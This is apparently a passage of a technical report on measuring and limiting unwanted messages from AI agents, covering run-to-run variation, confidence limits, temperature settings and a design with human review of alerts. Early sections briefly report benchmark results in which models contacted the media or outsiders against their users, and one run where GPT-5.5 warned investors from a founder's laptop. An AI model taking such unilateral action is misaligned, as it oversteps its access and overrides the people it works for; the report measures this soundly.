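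The researchers warn that they searched for scenarios in which models fail and adjusted those scenarios while testing particular models, so a low rate may only mean that they didn't find the version that would make that model fail. Their rates also don't account for how often such a situation arises. If an agent sends an unwanted message 15% of the time in a situation that arises once in 10,000 cases, that adds 1.5 messages per 100,000 cases.

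### What a rate of 60% means

Suppose the companion app's developers run it once on each of 100 harmless conversations and it sends 60 needless alerts. The app may have a 60% chance of sending an alert in every conversation, so the same conversation could produce an alert on one run and not on the next. Or it may always send an alert in 60 of the conversations and never in the other 40. The developers can distinguish these two cases by running the app five times on each conversation instead of once.

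| How the app behaves | Sends, one run per conversation | All five runs send | No run sends | Runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% chance in every conversation | 60% | 8% | 1% | 91% |
| Always sends in 60% of conversations, never in the rest | 60% | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Always in 50%, never in 30%, half the time in 20% | 60% | 51% | 31% | 19% |

The remedy depends on whether the app always sends an alert in certain conversations or has the same 60% chance of sending one in every conversation. Reading the conversations that produced an alert helps in the first case but reveals little in the second.

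SnitchBench measures variation within one case. Grok 4 received the same documents in all 20 runs and contacted the media in 9 of them. The rates in *ToolAlignBench* are harder to interpret because they are averages over many cases. Gemma contacted outsiders in 139 of 320 runs (43.4%), with five runs on each of 64 scenarios. It could have done so every time in about 28 scenarios and never in the others, or on some runs in nearly all of them. The actual pattern is probably in between, since the cases clearly differed. Averaged over all the models, the override rate was 42.5% for environmental documents but 24.4% for those about labour rights.

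Lynch and colleagues found that GPT-5.5's behavior varied widely between runs of a fraud scenario in which a startup founder asks an agent to send investors a misleading notice. GPT-5.5 helped with the cover-up in some runs and refused in at least one. In another, it sent the notice, found stronger evidence of fraud, and then warned the investors from the founder's laptop. Some of this variation comes from a second model, which plays the founder and writes new messages in each run. To isolate the agent's own inconsistency, developers have to replay exactly the same input.

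*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) recommends a single number for this, the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between cases. For a sending decision, let pᵢ be the send probability in case i and p̄ the average over all cases. Then

between-case variance = average of (pᵢ − p̄)²

within-case variance = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

and the two add up to p̄(1 − p̄), which is 0.24 when the average is 60%. The intraclass correlation is 0 if every conversation has the same 60% chance and 1 if the app always or never sends. For the mixed pattern in the table, the within-case variance is 0.05 and the between-case variance is 0.19, so the correlation is 0.19 / 0.24, or about 0.79.

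Developers can only estimate the send probability for each case from the share of a few runs in which the agent sends the message. These shares differ by chance even if every case has the same send probability. If that probability is 60% and each case is run five times, the variance of the shares would be 0.6 × 0.4 / 5 = 0.048. Developers have to subtract this from the observed variance before they conclude that the cases differ.

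### More cases or more runs?

For an accurate average, more cases usually help more than more runs. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the variance of a test's average result for n cases with K runs each:

variance = (between-case variance + within-case variance / K) / n

With the mixed pattern above, running each of 100 conversations five times instead of once lowers the variance by 17%, while running 500 different conversations once each lowers it by 80%. Repeating a conversation reduces only the within-case part of the variance, which is small here.

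Miller also warns against treating repeated runs as independent observations. If the app either always or never sends the message in a given conversation, five runs on each of 100 conversations provide no more information than one run on each. A developer who calculates the margin of error as if there were 500 separate conversations will get less than half the correct figure.

Developers can't detect inconsistency if they run each case only once. A sensible plan is to run many conversations two or three times each (Larsen also advises three runs at a low temperature), then do many more runs of those where the decision changed or where an unwanted message would do the most harm.

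### When a test shows no messages

A test that produces no unwanted messages puts an upper limit on their rate, but the limit is often higher than people expect. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits a 1983 medical paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand with warning that observing no events doesn't mean there is no risk.

If the true rate is r and the runs are independent, the chance of N runs without a message is (1 − r)ᴺ. The usual 95% limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

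(1 − r)ᴺ = 0.05

If an agent sends no unwanted messages in 300 test runs, the 95% upper limit on its rate of unwanted messages is about 1%. An agent with a higher rate would send at least one in such a test more than 95% of the time. The true rate may be much lower, or zero, but at 1%, an app that makes 100,000 decisions would send about 1,000 unwanted messages. For larger tests, dividing 3 by the number of runs gives a good approximation of the limit.

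| Runs without an unwanted message | Highest rate still possible at 95% confidence | Messages in 100,000 cases at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 26,000 |
| 20 | 14% | 14,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

One message in 300 runs raises the limit to about 1.6%.

*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) applies the same formula to agents that need human approval for each action until they have a clean record. Ten clean runs can't rule out a failure rate of one in four. Even with a limit of 0.5% per action, an agent at that limit would average five failures in 1,000 unattended actions and have a 99.3% chance of at least one.

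The limit should depend on the harm. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a regulator who thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and who initially thinks the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. If an unsafe model would do harm in one run in 100, the regulator needs at least 915 clean runs. For one in 1,000 the number is 9,204, and for one in 10,000 it is 92,097. These numbers are about three times those from the 95% formula because the standard is stricter.

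All of this assumes that runs are independent, but repeated runs on the same case often aren't. Suppose the companion app always sends a needless alert in 1% of harmless conversations and never in the others. The table shows the chance that a test of 300 runs produces no needless alerts.

| Test | Chance of seeing no alert |
|---|---|
| 300 conversations, one run each | 5% |
| 60 conversations, five runs each | 55% |
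| 10 conversations, 30 runs each | 90% |
| One conversation, 300 runs | 99% |

If every conversation had the same 1% chance instead, all four tests would miss it 5% of the time. Since developers don't know in advance which pattern applies, they should base the limit on the number of different conversations. For instance, GPT-4o-mini never contacted an outside party in its 640 runs in *ToolAlignBench*. Counting every run gives a limit of about 0.5%, but counting only the 128 scenarios gives 2.3%. Both limits apply to real company documents only if those documents resemble the ones in the test.

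### Forecasting messages too rare to see

Thirty thousand test conversations may be more than a small company can collect. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, learn more from each conversation by measuring the probability of the unwanted behaviour, even when it doesn't occur. This is easy when an app answers with one token, because the developer can read the probability of "yes" directly. The developer can then tell a conversation with a 0.1% chance of an alert from one with a 0.0001% chance, although both would almost certainly produce no alert in ten runs.

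If n conversations have send probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one message is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Much of the risk of an unwanted message often comes from the few cases most likely to produce one, and a service that handles more cases than the test did will encounter some that are riskier than any in the test. Jones and colleagues found that the highest probability rises with the number of cases, and that each tenfold increase in that number multiplies the logarithm of the highest probability by roughly the same factor.

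Suppose that in a test of 1,000 harmless conversations, one in 100 has at least a 0.01% (10⁻⁴) chance of an alert, and one in 1,000 has at least a 0.1% (10⁻³) chance. The exponent shrinks to three quarters of its size when the conversations are ten times rarer. If this pattern continues, the exponent would be −2.25 for one conversation in 10,000 and about −1.69 for one in 100,000, which is a 2% chance of an alert. The developers could then expect about one conversation with at least a 2% chance in the first 100,000, though the highest chance in their test was only about 0.1%.

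Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten highest values in a test. When they used 900 test questions to forecast the risk for 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse, such as requests for help with dangerous chemicals, were within a factor of ten of the true risk. That is accurate enough to tell a negligible problem from a serious one, but not to guarantee a particular number of false alarms. The forecast depends heavily on which cases happen to supply the ten highest values, and it is reliable only if the test cases resemble those in use. It also takes much more computation for an agent that reasons before it answers, because the developer has to estimate each probability from many complete runs.

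### Testing at the temperature in use

Suppose the app's model gives "yes" a 10% probability at T = 1 in a harmless conversation. At T = 0 the answer is always "no", so 300 test runs produce no alerts and seem to show that the rate is below 1%. If the developers then deploy the app at T = 1, it sends a needless alert in one run out of ten. There is nothing wrong with the formula for the limit, but it applies only to the settings in the test. (The 300 runs at T = 0 are also really one observation, apart from rounding on the server.)

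Testing at a higher temperature than the deployed one can also mislead. If the app runs at T = 0.2, a test at T = 1 overstates the chance of an alert in this conversation and understates it in conversations where "yes" is the more likely answer.

In a section titled "Don't touch the thermostat!", Miller advises against lowering the temperature during testing to make results vary less from run to run, unless the aim is to study the model at the new temperature. In one of Miller's examples, a model answers true-or-false questions with a single token. At T = 1, its chance of being right is spread evenly across questions between one third and 100%, so its average score is 67%. At T = 0, it always answers correctly where that chance was above 50% and never where it was below, so the score rises to 75%. The variance between questions also grows about fivefold. The same arithmetic applies to alerts,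 so a test at T = 0 could show a send rate of 75% for an app that will send 67% of the time at T = 1.

Keluskar and colleagues don't state the temperature they used, so a developer who plans to run one of their models at 0.2 can't rely on the rates they report, even for similar documents.

A measured rate also applies to only one version of the model. In one simulation in *Avalon-M1* (2026), a group of agents could report concerns to an independent inspector. At an early point in training, the agents did so in all 30 runs. At every later point tested, starting at twice as many training steps, they did so in at most 7% of runs. An update to the companion app's model could change its alert rate just as much, in either direction, so the developers would have to repeat their test before switching to it.

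## Can temperature still be set on current models?

Developers can no longer set a temperature of 0.2 on many of the newest models. Anthropic's recent models reject it, OpenAI's reasoning models don't support it, and DeepSeek R1 accepts but ignores it. The setting still works on some older hosted models and on many open-weight models.

### What each provider allows

With Claude Opus 4.7, on 16 April 2026, Anthropic began rejecting requests that set temperature, top-p or top-k to anything but the default. According to its *Claude Platform release notes*, these requests return a 400 error, the standard code for an invalid request. Anthropic applied the same rule to Opus 4.8 in May, Sonnet 5 in June and Haiku 5.5 in October. For Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, the *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave out all three settings.

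The default temperature is high for anyone who wants consistent decisions. AWS's reference page *Claude Fable 5.1*, which covers the previous Fable model, lists 1.0 as the only permitted temperature and 0.99 as the only permitted top-p.

The clearest account for OpenAI's models is in *Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026), an experiment in which language models sat a graduate economics exam. Akimitsu quotes Microsoft's documentation from April 2026, which lists temperature and top-p as unsupported on OpenAI's reasoning models, including the GPT-5 series. A request that sets temperature returns a 400 error when sent directly to OpenAI.

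Microsoft also lists token probabilities and logit bias as unsupported on these models, so the companion app's developers can't read the probability of "yes" or add a constant to its score. To apply a sending threshold, they have to ask the model for a probability or count its answers over repeated runs.

According to DeepSeek's documentation, which Akimitsu also quotes, setting a temperature on its reasoning model "will not trigger an error but will also have no effect".

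Google still offers a temperature setting. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* describes temperature, top-p and a seed, but notes that the available parameters differ between models and that a fixed seed doesn't guarantee identical output. When Google released Gemini 3 in 2025, it advised developers to keep the temperature at its default of 1.0 and warned that lower values could make the model repeat itself or do worse on hard problems.

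Akimitsu's checks date from June 2026 and did not cover GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. The GPT-5 restriction and the Gemini 3 advice may not carry over to those models, so developers have to check each new model.

### When the setting fails without an error

If the companion app's developers switch to Claude Opus 4.7 and still send a temperature of 0.2, every request fails, and their first test reveals the problem. The error becomes dangerous if they change the model in the live app without testing, because an app that treats a failed request as a "no" would then never alert anyone.

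The same request may succeed through an intermediary. OpenRouter, a gateway that passes requests on to many providers, ignores the temperature for Claude Opus 4.7 and processes the rest of the request. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* describes the same behaviour for Sonnet 5. An app that uses the gateway can therefore show a temperature of 0.2 in its settings while the model runs at 1.

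Suppose the app asks Opus 4.7 for a one-word answer through OpenRouter, which leaves reasoning off for this model unless a developer turns it on. In the earlier example of 100,000 harmless conversations, each with a 10% chance of "yes" at T = 1, the developers would expect about two false alarms but get about 10,000.

| Model and route | What happens to a temperature of 0.2 |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 and later Claude models, directly | error |
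| Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 5, through OpenRouter | ignored |
| OpenAI's o-series and GPT-5 family, directly | error |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5, through OpenRouter | ignored |
| DeepSeek R1 | ignored |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 | applied |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemma 4, Qwen's instruct models | applied |

Researchers, too, can set a temperature that has no effect. In Akimitsu's experiment, 38 models answered four versions of each of 60 problems, five times per version, and every request specified temperature 0. The setting had no effect on at least six of the models: four from the GPT-5 family, DeepSeek R1 and Claude Opus 4.7. Akimitsu counts Claude among the models that apply the setting, but OpenRouter, which handled all the requests, ignores it for Opus 4.7. The experiment's average consistency therefore combines results from models at temperature 0 with results from models at their default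 setting.

Akimitsu tested two of these cases directly. GPT-5.5 returned a normal answer through OpenRouter at a temperature of 1.5. This shows only that the gateway accepts the value. The evidence that the value has no effect comes from Microsoft's list. Akimitsu also gave DeepSeek R1 the same problem twice at temperature 0. Both final answers were right, but the derivations differed token by token, and the amount of reasoning differed by about 13%. In pilot runs, R1 changed its final answer on about one question in five. Rounding on the server could also cause such differences, so these results are consistent with DeepSeek's documentation but don't prove it correct.

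### Defaults that change

If a developer doesn't set a temperature, the model runs at the provider's default, as it did in the grading tool that Tamba tested. Defaults can also differ between one company's products. Until February 2025, the default at Anthropic was 0 for new prompts in the Console, a website for trying out prompts, and 1 in the API, the interface that apps use. Anthropic's *Release Notes* record that the company then changed the Console's default to 1 to match the API. Before that, a developer could test an alert prompt in the Console and see the same answer every time, then use the prompt in an app and get answers that varied.

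In May 2025, Anthropic lowered the default top-p from 0.999 to 0.99 for all its models, to improve answers and reduce errors with tools. For a one-token decision at T = 1, the new default removes any answer with a probability below 1%. If "yes" has a 0.5% chance in each of 100,000 harmless conversations, an app sends about 500 false alarms under the old default and none under the new one. But an app that repeats the question to catch a rare "yes" would never get one this unlikely under the new default.

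Silently ignoring the temperature setting or replacing it with a default is more dangerous than returning an error, because the app keeps working and no one notices the problem until they compare its decisions with what its developers expected. A test of the finished app still measures the right send rate, since it runs at whatever temperature the model really uses. Developers go wrong when they rely on the two-option formula, or on results from an older model that did apply a temperature of 0.2.

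Developers can test whether the temperature setting works for one-token answers. They find a conversation in which the model answers "yes" on about 70% of runs at the default temperature of 1, then run it 20 times at 0.2. If the setting works, all 20 answers will be "yes" about 75% of the time. If it has no effect, that will happen less than 0.1% of the time. Models that reason before answering need a looser test, such as whether their texts become clearly more alike at the lower setting.

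### Why providers removed it

Google warns against changing the temperature on Gemini 3 because lower values can make the model perform worse. Anthropic's public notes on removing the temperature setting give instructions but little explanation. For Sonnet 5, Anthropic's *Migration guide* recommends guiding the model's behaviour with prompts instead.

*Opus 4.7 Breaking Changes, Bedrock GA & Vision Guide* (2026), an outside guide, reports that Anthropic also tells developers temperature 0 never guaranteed identical outputs. This is true, but in Larsen's study of refusals, flips were still less than half as common at temperature 0 as at 1.0.

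Other explanations are guesses. AI Beat (2026) suggests that Anthropic is deliberately replacing low-level settings with broader ones, such as the effort level. Another possible reason is watermarking, which hides a statistical pattern in text so that software can recognise it as AI-written. Some watermarks steer the random choice of tokens, and a low temperature leaves less randomness to steer. Anthropic warned in November 2026 that text from Claude Sonnet 4.6 may lack its watermark if the developer changed the temperature. But the company hasn't given watermarking as its reason for removing the setting.

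A prompt instruction such as "if in doubt, send the alert" changes the model's scores, so it can raise the chance of "yes" from 40% to 90%, which no temperature below 1 can do. But the answer is still drawn at random, so even at 90% the model answers "no" in one run out of ten on average.

### What the effort setting does

Anthropic's main replacement is effort, which has five levels from low to max. *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* describes it as the control for how deeply the model thinks, how long it takes and how much it costs. At low effort, the model still samples each token at its default temperature, so choosing low effort does not have the same effect as choosing a low temperature.

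Effort could indirectly make decisions more or less consistent. With more reasoning, separate runs may agree more often because more of them find the right answer, but longer reasoning also contains more points at which two runs can diverge. There is little direct evidence. Akimitsu left every model at its default reasoning setting, so the experiment can only compare models that reason by default with models that have no reasoning mode.

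That comparison used problems with and without an irrelevant passage. Adding the passage made the reasoning models' answers less consistent and the other models' answers more consistent, because the other models tended to repeat the same wrong answer. Both shifts were less than a tenth of an answer change per five runs, and only five of the models had no reasoning mode. This isn't enough evidence to predict how moving from medium to high effort would affect an alert. The companion app's developers would need to run the same conversations several times at each level and count how often the decision changes.

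A request that omits the effort setting also gets a silent default, which is high on Claude Opus 5, medium on Opus 5.5 and high on Fable 5.2. Anthropic notes that in a move from Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.2, the difference appears "only as different cost, latency, and results". Gateways can ignore this setting too. OpenRouter disregarded its main effort setting on recent Claude models until 22 June 2026, when apps that had been requesting low effort began to get it without any change to their code.

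The new models also make it harder to get a one-word decision. Claude Fable 5.2 always has thinking switched on, and telling it to answer directly doesn't stop it from thinking at medium effort or above. Its thinking counts towards the output limit, so an app that allows only a few tokens, enough for "yes", may receive no answer.

Code that reads the first part of the response as the answer can also fail, because thinking now comes first and its text is hidden by default. If the companion app's parser treats anything other than "yes" as a "no", both problems cause missed alerts. Developers can still turn thinking off in Claude Opus 5 at high effort or below, but its temperature stays at the default.

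### Where a low temperature is still available

Some older hosted models still let developers change the temperature. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, developers can set either temperature or top-p on Claude Haiku 4.5, but not both. The watermark warning implies that Sonnet 4.6 also accepts a changed temperature.

These models won't be available for long. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2026, a year after its release, and scheduled Sonnet 4.5 for retirement on 30 November with two months' notice. The replacements it recommended, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5.5, both reject a low temperature. In August, Anthropic also removed the temperature parameter from version 1.0 of its Python library, so existing code may need changes even for models that accept the setting. A developer who chooses an older model to keep a temperature of 0.2 will probably lose that option within a year.

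Open-weight models don't have this problem, since developers can keep a copy. Akimitsu lists Gemma 4, Mistral Medium 3.5 and several Qwen and DeepSeek models as applying temperature. On the economics problems, the 16 open models averaged 53.0% accuracy and the 21 closed models 51.7%. Each correct answer cost $0.014 with the open models and $0.036 with the closed ones. But the most accurate model was closed, and the comparison didn't include newer closed models such as Claude Fable 5.2.

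Calling an open model through a gateway brings back some of the variation. OpenRouter normally spreads requests across several companies that host the same model, and some of them store its weights with fewer bits. Two identical requests at temperature 0 can therefore reach slightly different versions of the model. The hosts also set different limits on output length. For DeepSeek R1, one host stopped at about 4,000 tokens and another at about 16,000, so the companion app could get an answer from the second host but only a cut-off chain of reasoning from the first.

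Developers can tell the gateway which hosts to use, but requests can fail if the gateway finds no match for a host's name. This happened when Akimitsu tried to pin each model to a named host. Excluding unsuitable hosts worked better, because excluding a name that matches nothing has no effect.

Developers who run the model on their own servers control its temperature, precision and software versions. They also get the token probabilities and logit bias that OpenAI's reasoning models lack. But they have to pay for the hardware and keep it running, because the companion app can't alert anyone if the server goes down overnight.

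## How should an agent that sends high-stakes messages be set up?

The model should estimate how likely the danger is, ordinary code should decide whether to send the message, and a person should check the uncertain cases. Temperature matters much less in this design, which helps because many new models don't let developers set it. Researchers have mostly tested the parts separately, so developers still have to measure how well the full design works for their own agent.

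### From the conversation to a decision

The companion app first collects everything it will use and saves a copy that later steps can't change. On every run, ordinary code collects the current conversation, the past week's messages, the user's medicines and any recent alerts. Its queries are fixed, so they find the prescription for blood thinners whichever word the model might have searched for. If the model suggests extra searches, the code should run them all before it saves the copy.

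The model reads the saved copy and estimates the probability that the user is in real danger. It should do this in a separate request, outside the chat with the user. Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse* reports that OpenAI admitted its model's safety performance can get worse in long conversations. The prompt should define danger, for example as an injury that needs medical care within a day. It shouldn't mention how bad each mistake would be, because that can distort the estimate. The code then corrects the estimate using past conversations whose outcomes the developers know.

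A single estimate may depend on where the model's reasoning happens to start. In the earlier example, the model started from the head injury on 40% of runs, from the user's clear writing on 35% and from the request for privacy on 25%. Suppose those runs end in estimates of 25%, 3% and 4%. The average at T = 1 is 12%. At T = 0.2 it is about 17%, and greedy decoding returns 25% every time because it follows the most likely line of reasoning. Averaging five runs at T = 1 gives the less likely lines some weight. The average isn't necessarily more accurate, so the developers still have to check it against real outcomes.

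The code compares the result with fixed limits. With the earlier costs (1 for a false alarm, 20 for a missed alert and 0.5 for a review), cases between 2.5% and 50% go to a reviewer. Cases where the model returns no number also go to a reviewer, so a technical fault never counts as a "no".

The middle band also makes the app more consistent. With one estimate at T = 1 and a single threshold of 4.8%, the app would text the contact about the fall on 40% of runs. With an average of five estimates it would do so on 92%, because it would stay silent only if none of the five runs started from the head injury. With the band, the case goes to a reviewer every time, since all three estimates lie between 2.5% and 50%. (Two reviewers may still disagree, of course.)

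These limits apply when the reviewer is always right. If the reviewer misses 10% of the people in danger and sends a needless alert for 5% of the others, the band shrinks to between about 3% and 15%. Above 15%, it is better to send the alert straight away.

### Three conversations

The table shows how the design handles three conversations. In one, the user has hit their head on the bath, vomited twice and keeps nodding off. In another, the user "fell about laughing" at a film. The third is the conversation about the fall and the dizziness.

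| Conversation | Average estimate | Expected loss if silent | Expected loss with review | Expected loss if sent | What the app does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head injury, vomiting | 85% | 17.0 | 0.5 | 0.15 | sends the alert |
| Laughing at a film | 0.2% | 0.04 | 0.5 | 1.0 | stays silent |
| Fall, still dizzy | 12% | 2.4 | 0.5 | 0.88 | asks a reviewer |

In the two clear cases, the estimate could be well off without changing the decision. The app would still send the first alert if the estimate dropped from 85% to 55%, and would still send nothing about the film if the estimate rose tenfold.

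In the borderline case, the reviewer sees the saved copy, including Monday's message about dizziness and the new prescription. The reviewer can send the alert or first ask the user a question, such as whether they hit their head. A "yes" would be enough reason to send the alert, and getting no reply might be too.

The code also needs a rule for reviews that take too long. For instance, after 15 minutes it could apply the 4.8% threshold alone, so an alert at 12% would go out without a review.

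### Writing the message and keeping a record

The app writes the message only after it has decided to send one. If the model decides and writes in a single response, a random choice of words early in that response can affect whether the message is sent.

A fixed template is the safest option. It could include the user's name, a statement that they mentioned a fall, a request for the contact to check in, and a note that the app can't determine how serious the fall was. If a model drafts the text instead, code can check the name and length but can't easily check that every detail is true.

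The app should record the saved copy, the exact prompt, the model version and settings, every response, the correction and limits in force, the reviewer's decision and the final message, with a timestamp for each. Rerunning the model may produce different estimates, but the code always gives the same result from the recorded ones. The developers can therefore reconstruct a decision even after the provider has retired the model. They can also work out how many alerts a different limit would have produced, without calling the model again.

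### Which temperature to use

| Step | If the model accepts a temperature | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting extra searches | about 1, over several runs | several runs at the default |
| Estimating danger from token probabilities | any, if the developer reads them before scaling | use a stated number if the provider hides them |
| Stating a number once | 0 | average several runs instead |
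| Averaging stated numbers | 1 | the default |
| Counting yes answers | 1 | the default, if it is near 1 |
| Applying the limits | none (ordinary code) | none (ordinary code) |
| Summarizing the case for a reviewer | 0 to 0.2 | the default, with the original text alongside |
| Writing the message | 0.2, or a template | a template |

A temperature of 0.2 is sensible for short texts whose wording may vary a little, such as a summary or a message that a person will check. For a yes-or-no answer, 0 is better, because close cases can still flip at 0.2 and an app that asks only once gains nothing from that randomness. However, a model that works badly at low temperatures, as Google warned about Gemini 3, should run at its default temperature, with several estimates per case.

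Setting the temperature to 0 or 0.2 doesn't help when the model misjudges the danger or when rewording the same facts changes its answer. It also doesn't help when a missed alert is far worse than a false alarm but the app still switches from "no" to "yes" at a 50% probability of "yes". And a provider may ignore the setting.

Developers whose agent already runs at a temperature of 0.2 shouldn't switch it to 0 without testing the change first, because the switch removes any chance of an alert when "no" scores slightly higher than "yes".

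### One decision per case

The app should store its decision and keep it until something new happens. Asking again every hour about an unchanged conversation mostly adds more chances for a false alarm. A new message from the user should trigger a new estimate, and so should an unusual silence, such as when a person who writes every evening stops. If the user's condition seems to get worse after an alert, the app should be able to send another one.

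Each alert also needs its own identifier. If the messaging service times out and the app tries again, the identifier lets the service recognise the repeat, so the contact doesn't get the same text twice.

Nobody can reliably take back a text message, but the app can hold it for a few minutes and tell the user it will go out unless they cancel. Suppose 80% of users who are fine cancel, and 20% of those in danger cancel because they don't want to bother anyone. For the fall, with its 12% chance of danger, the expected loss drops from 0.88 to 0.66. For the head injury, it rises from 0.15 to 3.4. With these numbers, the option to cancel helps only when the chance of danger is below about 17%, so the app should send the message at once when the danger is clear. If the app holds the message and the user doesn't respond, it should still send it, because someone with a head injury may be unable to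 answer.

### Retesting after a change

The saved copies also make good test cases. The developers can keep a few hundred, including many with estimates near 2.5% and 50%, and rerun them before changing the model, prompt, server software or provider. They should compare the estimates as well as the decisions. If the estimate for the fall drops from 12% to 3%, the case still goes to a reviewer, but the old correction no longer applies to the new model.

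A new model can also run alongside the old one for a week, reading the same saved copies without being able to send anything. The provider of a hosted model may change its servers without notice, so it makes sense to rerun a small fixed set of tests every day. The tests should include sending a real message to a phone, because a correct decision doesn't help if the text never arrives.

### OpenAI's Trusted Contact

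Trusted Contact, which OpenAI launched in May 2026, has several of these features. A user nominates one adult, who has a week to accept. According to OpenAI's help page, *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, if the automated system flags a conversation for human review, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify their contact. (OpenAI's announcement adds that ChatGPT suggests ways for the user to start a conversation with that person.) Trained reviewers then read the conversation, and if they see a serious concern, the contact gets a short message by email, text or WhatsApp, or in the app.

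The sample message on the help page looks like a template. It names the user, says they discussed suicide in a way that may indicate a serious safety concern, and asks the contact to reach out. It also warns that the system may have misread the conversation.

OpenAI has a person review every alert before it goes out, even in clear cases. That makes sense if a false alarm does a lot of harm, as it might when the message is about suicide. If a false alarm has a weight of 10 instead of 1 and the other weights stay the same, the review band in the companion app's design runs from 2.5% to 95%.

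OpenAI aims to complete reviews in under an hour. It hasn't said how long they take, how many flagged conversations the reviewers reject, how many alerts are needless or how many people in danger the system misses. A spokesperson told NPR (2026) that adoption had been good but gave no numbers.

An alert can also go out only if someone has set up the feature. The NPR reporter and several other users had never seen ChatGPT mention it, and a colleague who opened a new account wasn't told about it either. When they asked ChatGPT directly, it first suggested they were thinking of another app. The feature also didn't work in voice conversations at the time. Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention clinic, told NPR she wants to see research on the feature's effects before she believes it saves lives.

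### Alerts to parents and police

Trusted Contact builds on an older system, already tested by outsiders, that alerts parents when a linked teenager's chats show signs of a crisis. When the teen version of ChatGPT launched in August 2026, OpenAI's head of youth and families said that full-time employees review all flagged content before the company notifies a parent, which it aims to do within an hour of the prompt, according to Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*.

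In Common Sense Media's risk assessment *ChatGPT for Teens*, testers posed as teenagers on more than a dozen new accounts linked to parents. They wrote openly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for periods ranging from under five minutes to an hour, and no parent got an alert. Common Sense Media is a watchdog organisation whose youth institute gets part of its funding from the OpenAI Foundation.

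In longer tests lasting weeks, parents got four alerts. Before the teen version launched, one arrived three hours after the first crisis-level message and another three days after it. The two alerts after the launch arrived within an hour of testing on those topics. Neither of the later alerts gave the time of the conversation, and neither was repeated, although the testers kept writing about the same subjects.

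Common Sense Media infers that alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is. OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, and the testers found that some of theirs had been linked for less time. The accounts that produced alerts had weeks of history but had probably also been linked for much longer, so the test can't fully separate the effect of history from that of linking time. The sample is also small. If only six of the new accounts met the three-hour requirement, zero alerts would be compatible with an alert rate of up to 39%.

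Even so, a parent who links an account during a crisis would presumably expect alerts to work immediately. The companion app's developers should tell users when alerts become active, and their tests should include a new user whose first message describes an emergency.

Alerts can arrive much faster. In Common Sense Media's evaluations of mental health apps made for teenagers, similar messages led to a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes. California will require alerts to parents under Adam's Law, which takes effect in July 2027, according to the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026).

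OpenAI's reviewers can also refer users to the police when they judge that someone poses an imminent threat to others, as Gizmodo reports. OpenAI made more than 200 such referrals in the third quarter of 2026, but Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that it gave no baseline. Without the number of flagged accounts or the outcomes of the referrals, nobody outside the company can tell whether 200 is too many or too few.

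One known failure happened after the review. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated tools flagged an account for graphic descriptions of gun violence. Several reviewers urged the company's leaders to alert the authorities, but the leaders declined and closed the account, according to earlier reporting recounted in Harrison Dupré's *OpenAI Just Published an Absolutely Bizarre Blog Post*. The user opened a new account and, about eight months later, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

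The case shows that human review helps only if someone has settled in advance who makes the final decision and by what standard. But it is a single case, known because it ended so badly, so we can't tell from it how many similar accounts belonged to harmless people.

| System | Who receives the message | Human review | Stated time goal | Published error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted Contact | an adult the user chose | every alert | review in under an hour | none |
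| Parental alerts | a linked parent | every alert | notice within an hour | none from OpenAI |
| Police referrals | law enforcement | yes, and leaders overruled reviewers in one known case | none given | none |

OpenAI does publish counts of another kind of report, those it sends to NCMEC, the US clearing house for child exploitation cases. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 from January to June 2026. OpenAI's first Community Safety Report is due in early 2027, with updates every six months, according to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*. A count of alerts would be a start, but the share that were needless would be a better measure of how well the system works.

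### Delay, cost, privacy and overload

An hour is a long wait for someone with a head injury, so the developers can include the harm from the delay in the calculation. If waiting for a reviewer does a person in danger 1 unit of harm on the same scale, which is 5% of the harm of a missed alert, the review band narrows from 2.5–50% to about 2.6–25%. If waiting does more than about 9.5 units of harm, nearly half the harm of a missed alert, a review is never worthwhile and the app should use the 4.8% threshold alone. The harm from waiting is another reason to set a deadline for reviews.

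Reviewers are also expensive. If the companion app handles 100,000 conversations a day and 1% fall in the middle band, reviews of five minutes each take 83 hours of work a day, enough for ten or eleven people. Making five estimates per conversation also takes 500,000 model calls a day. The app can avoid most of those calls by running the model once on every conversation and repeating only if the first estimate is above, say, 0.5%. The conversation about the fall would always get the repeat estimates, since even its lowest estimate is 3%.

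In *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens*, Common Sense Media judged apps that include licensed professionals to be safer. This is some evidence that involving trained people is worth the money, though it doesn't isolate the effect of having them review alerts.

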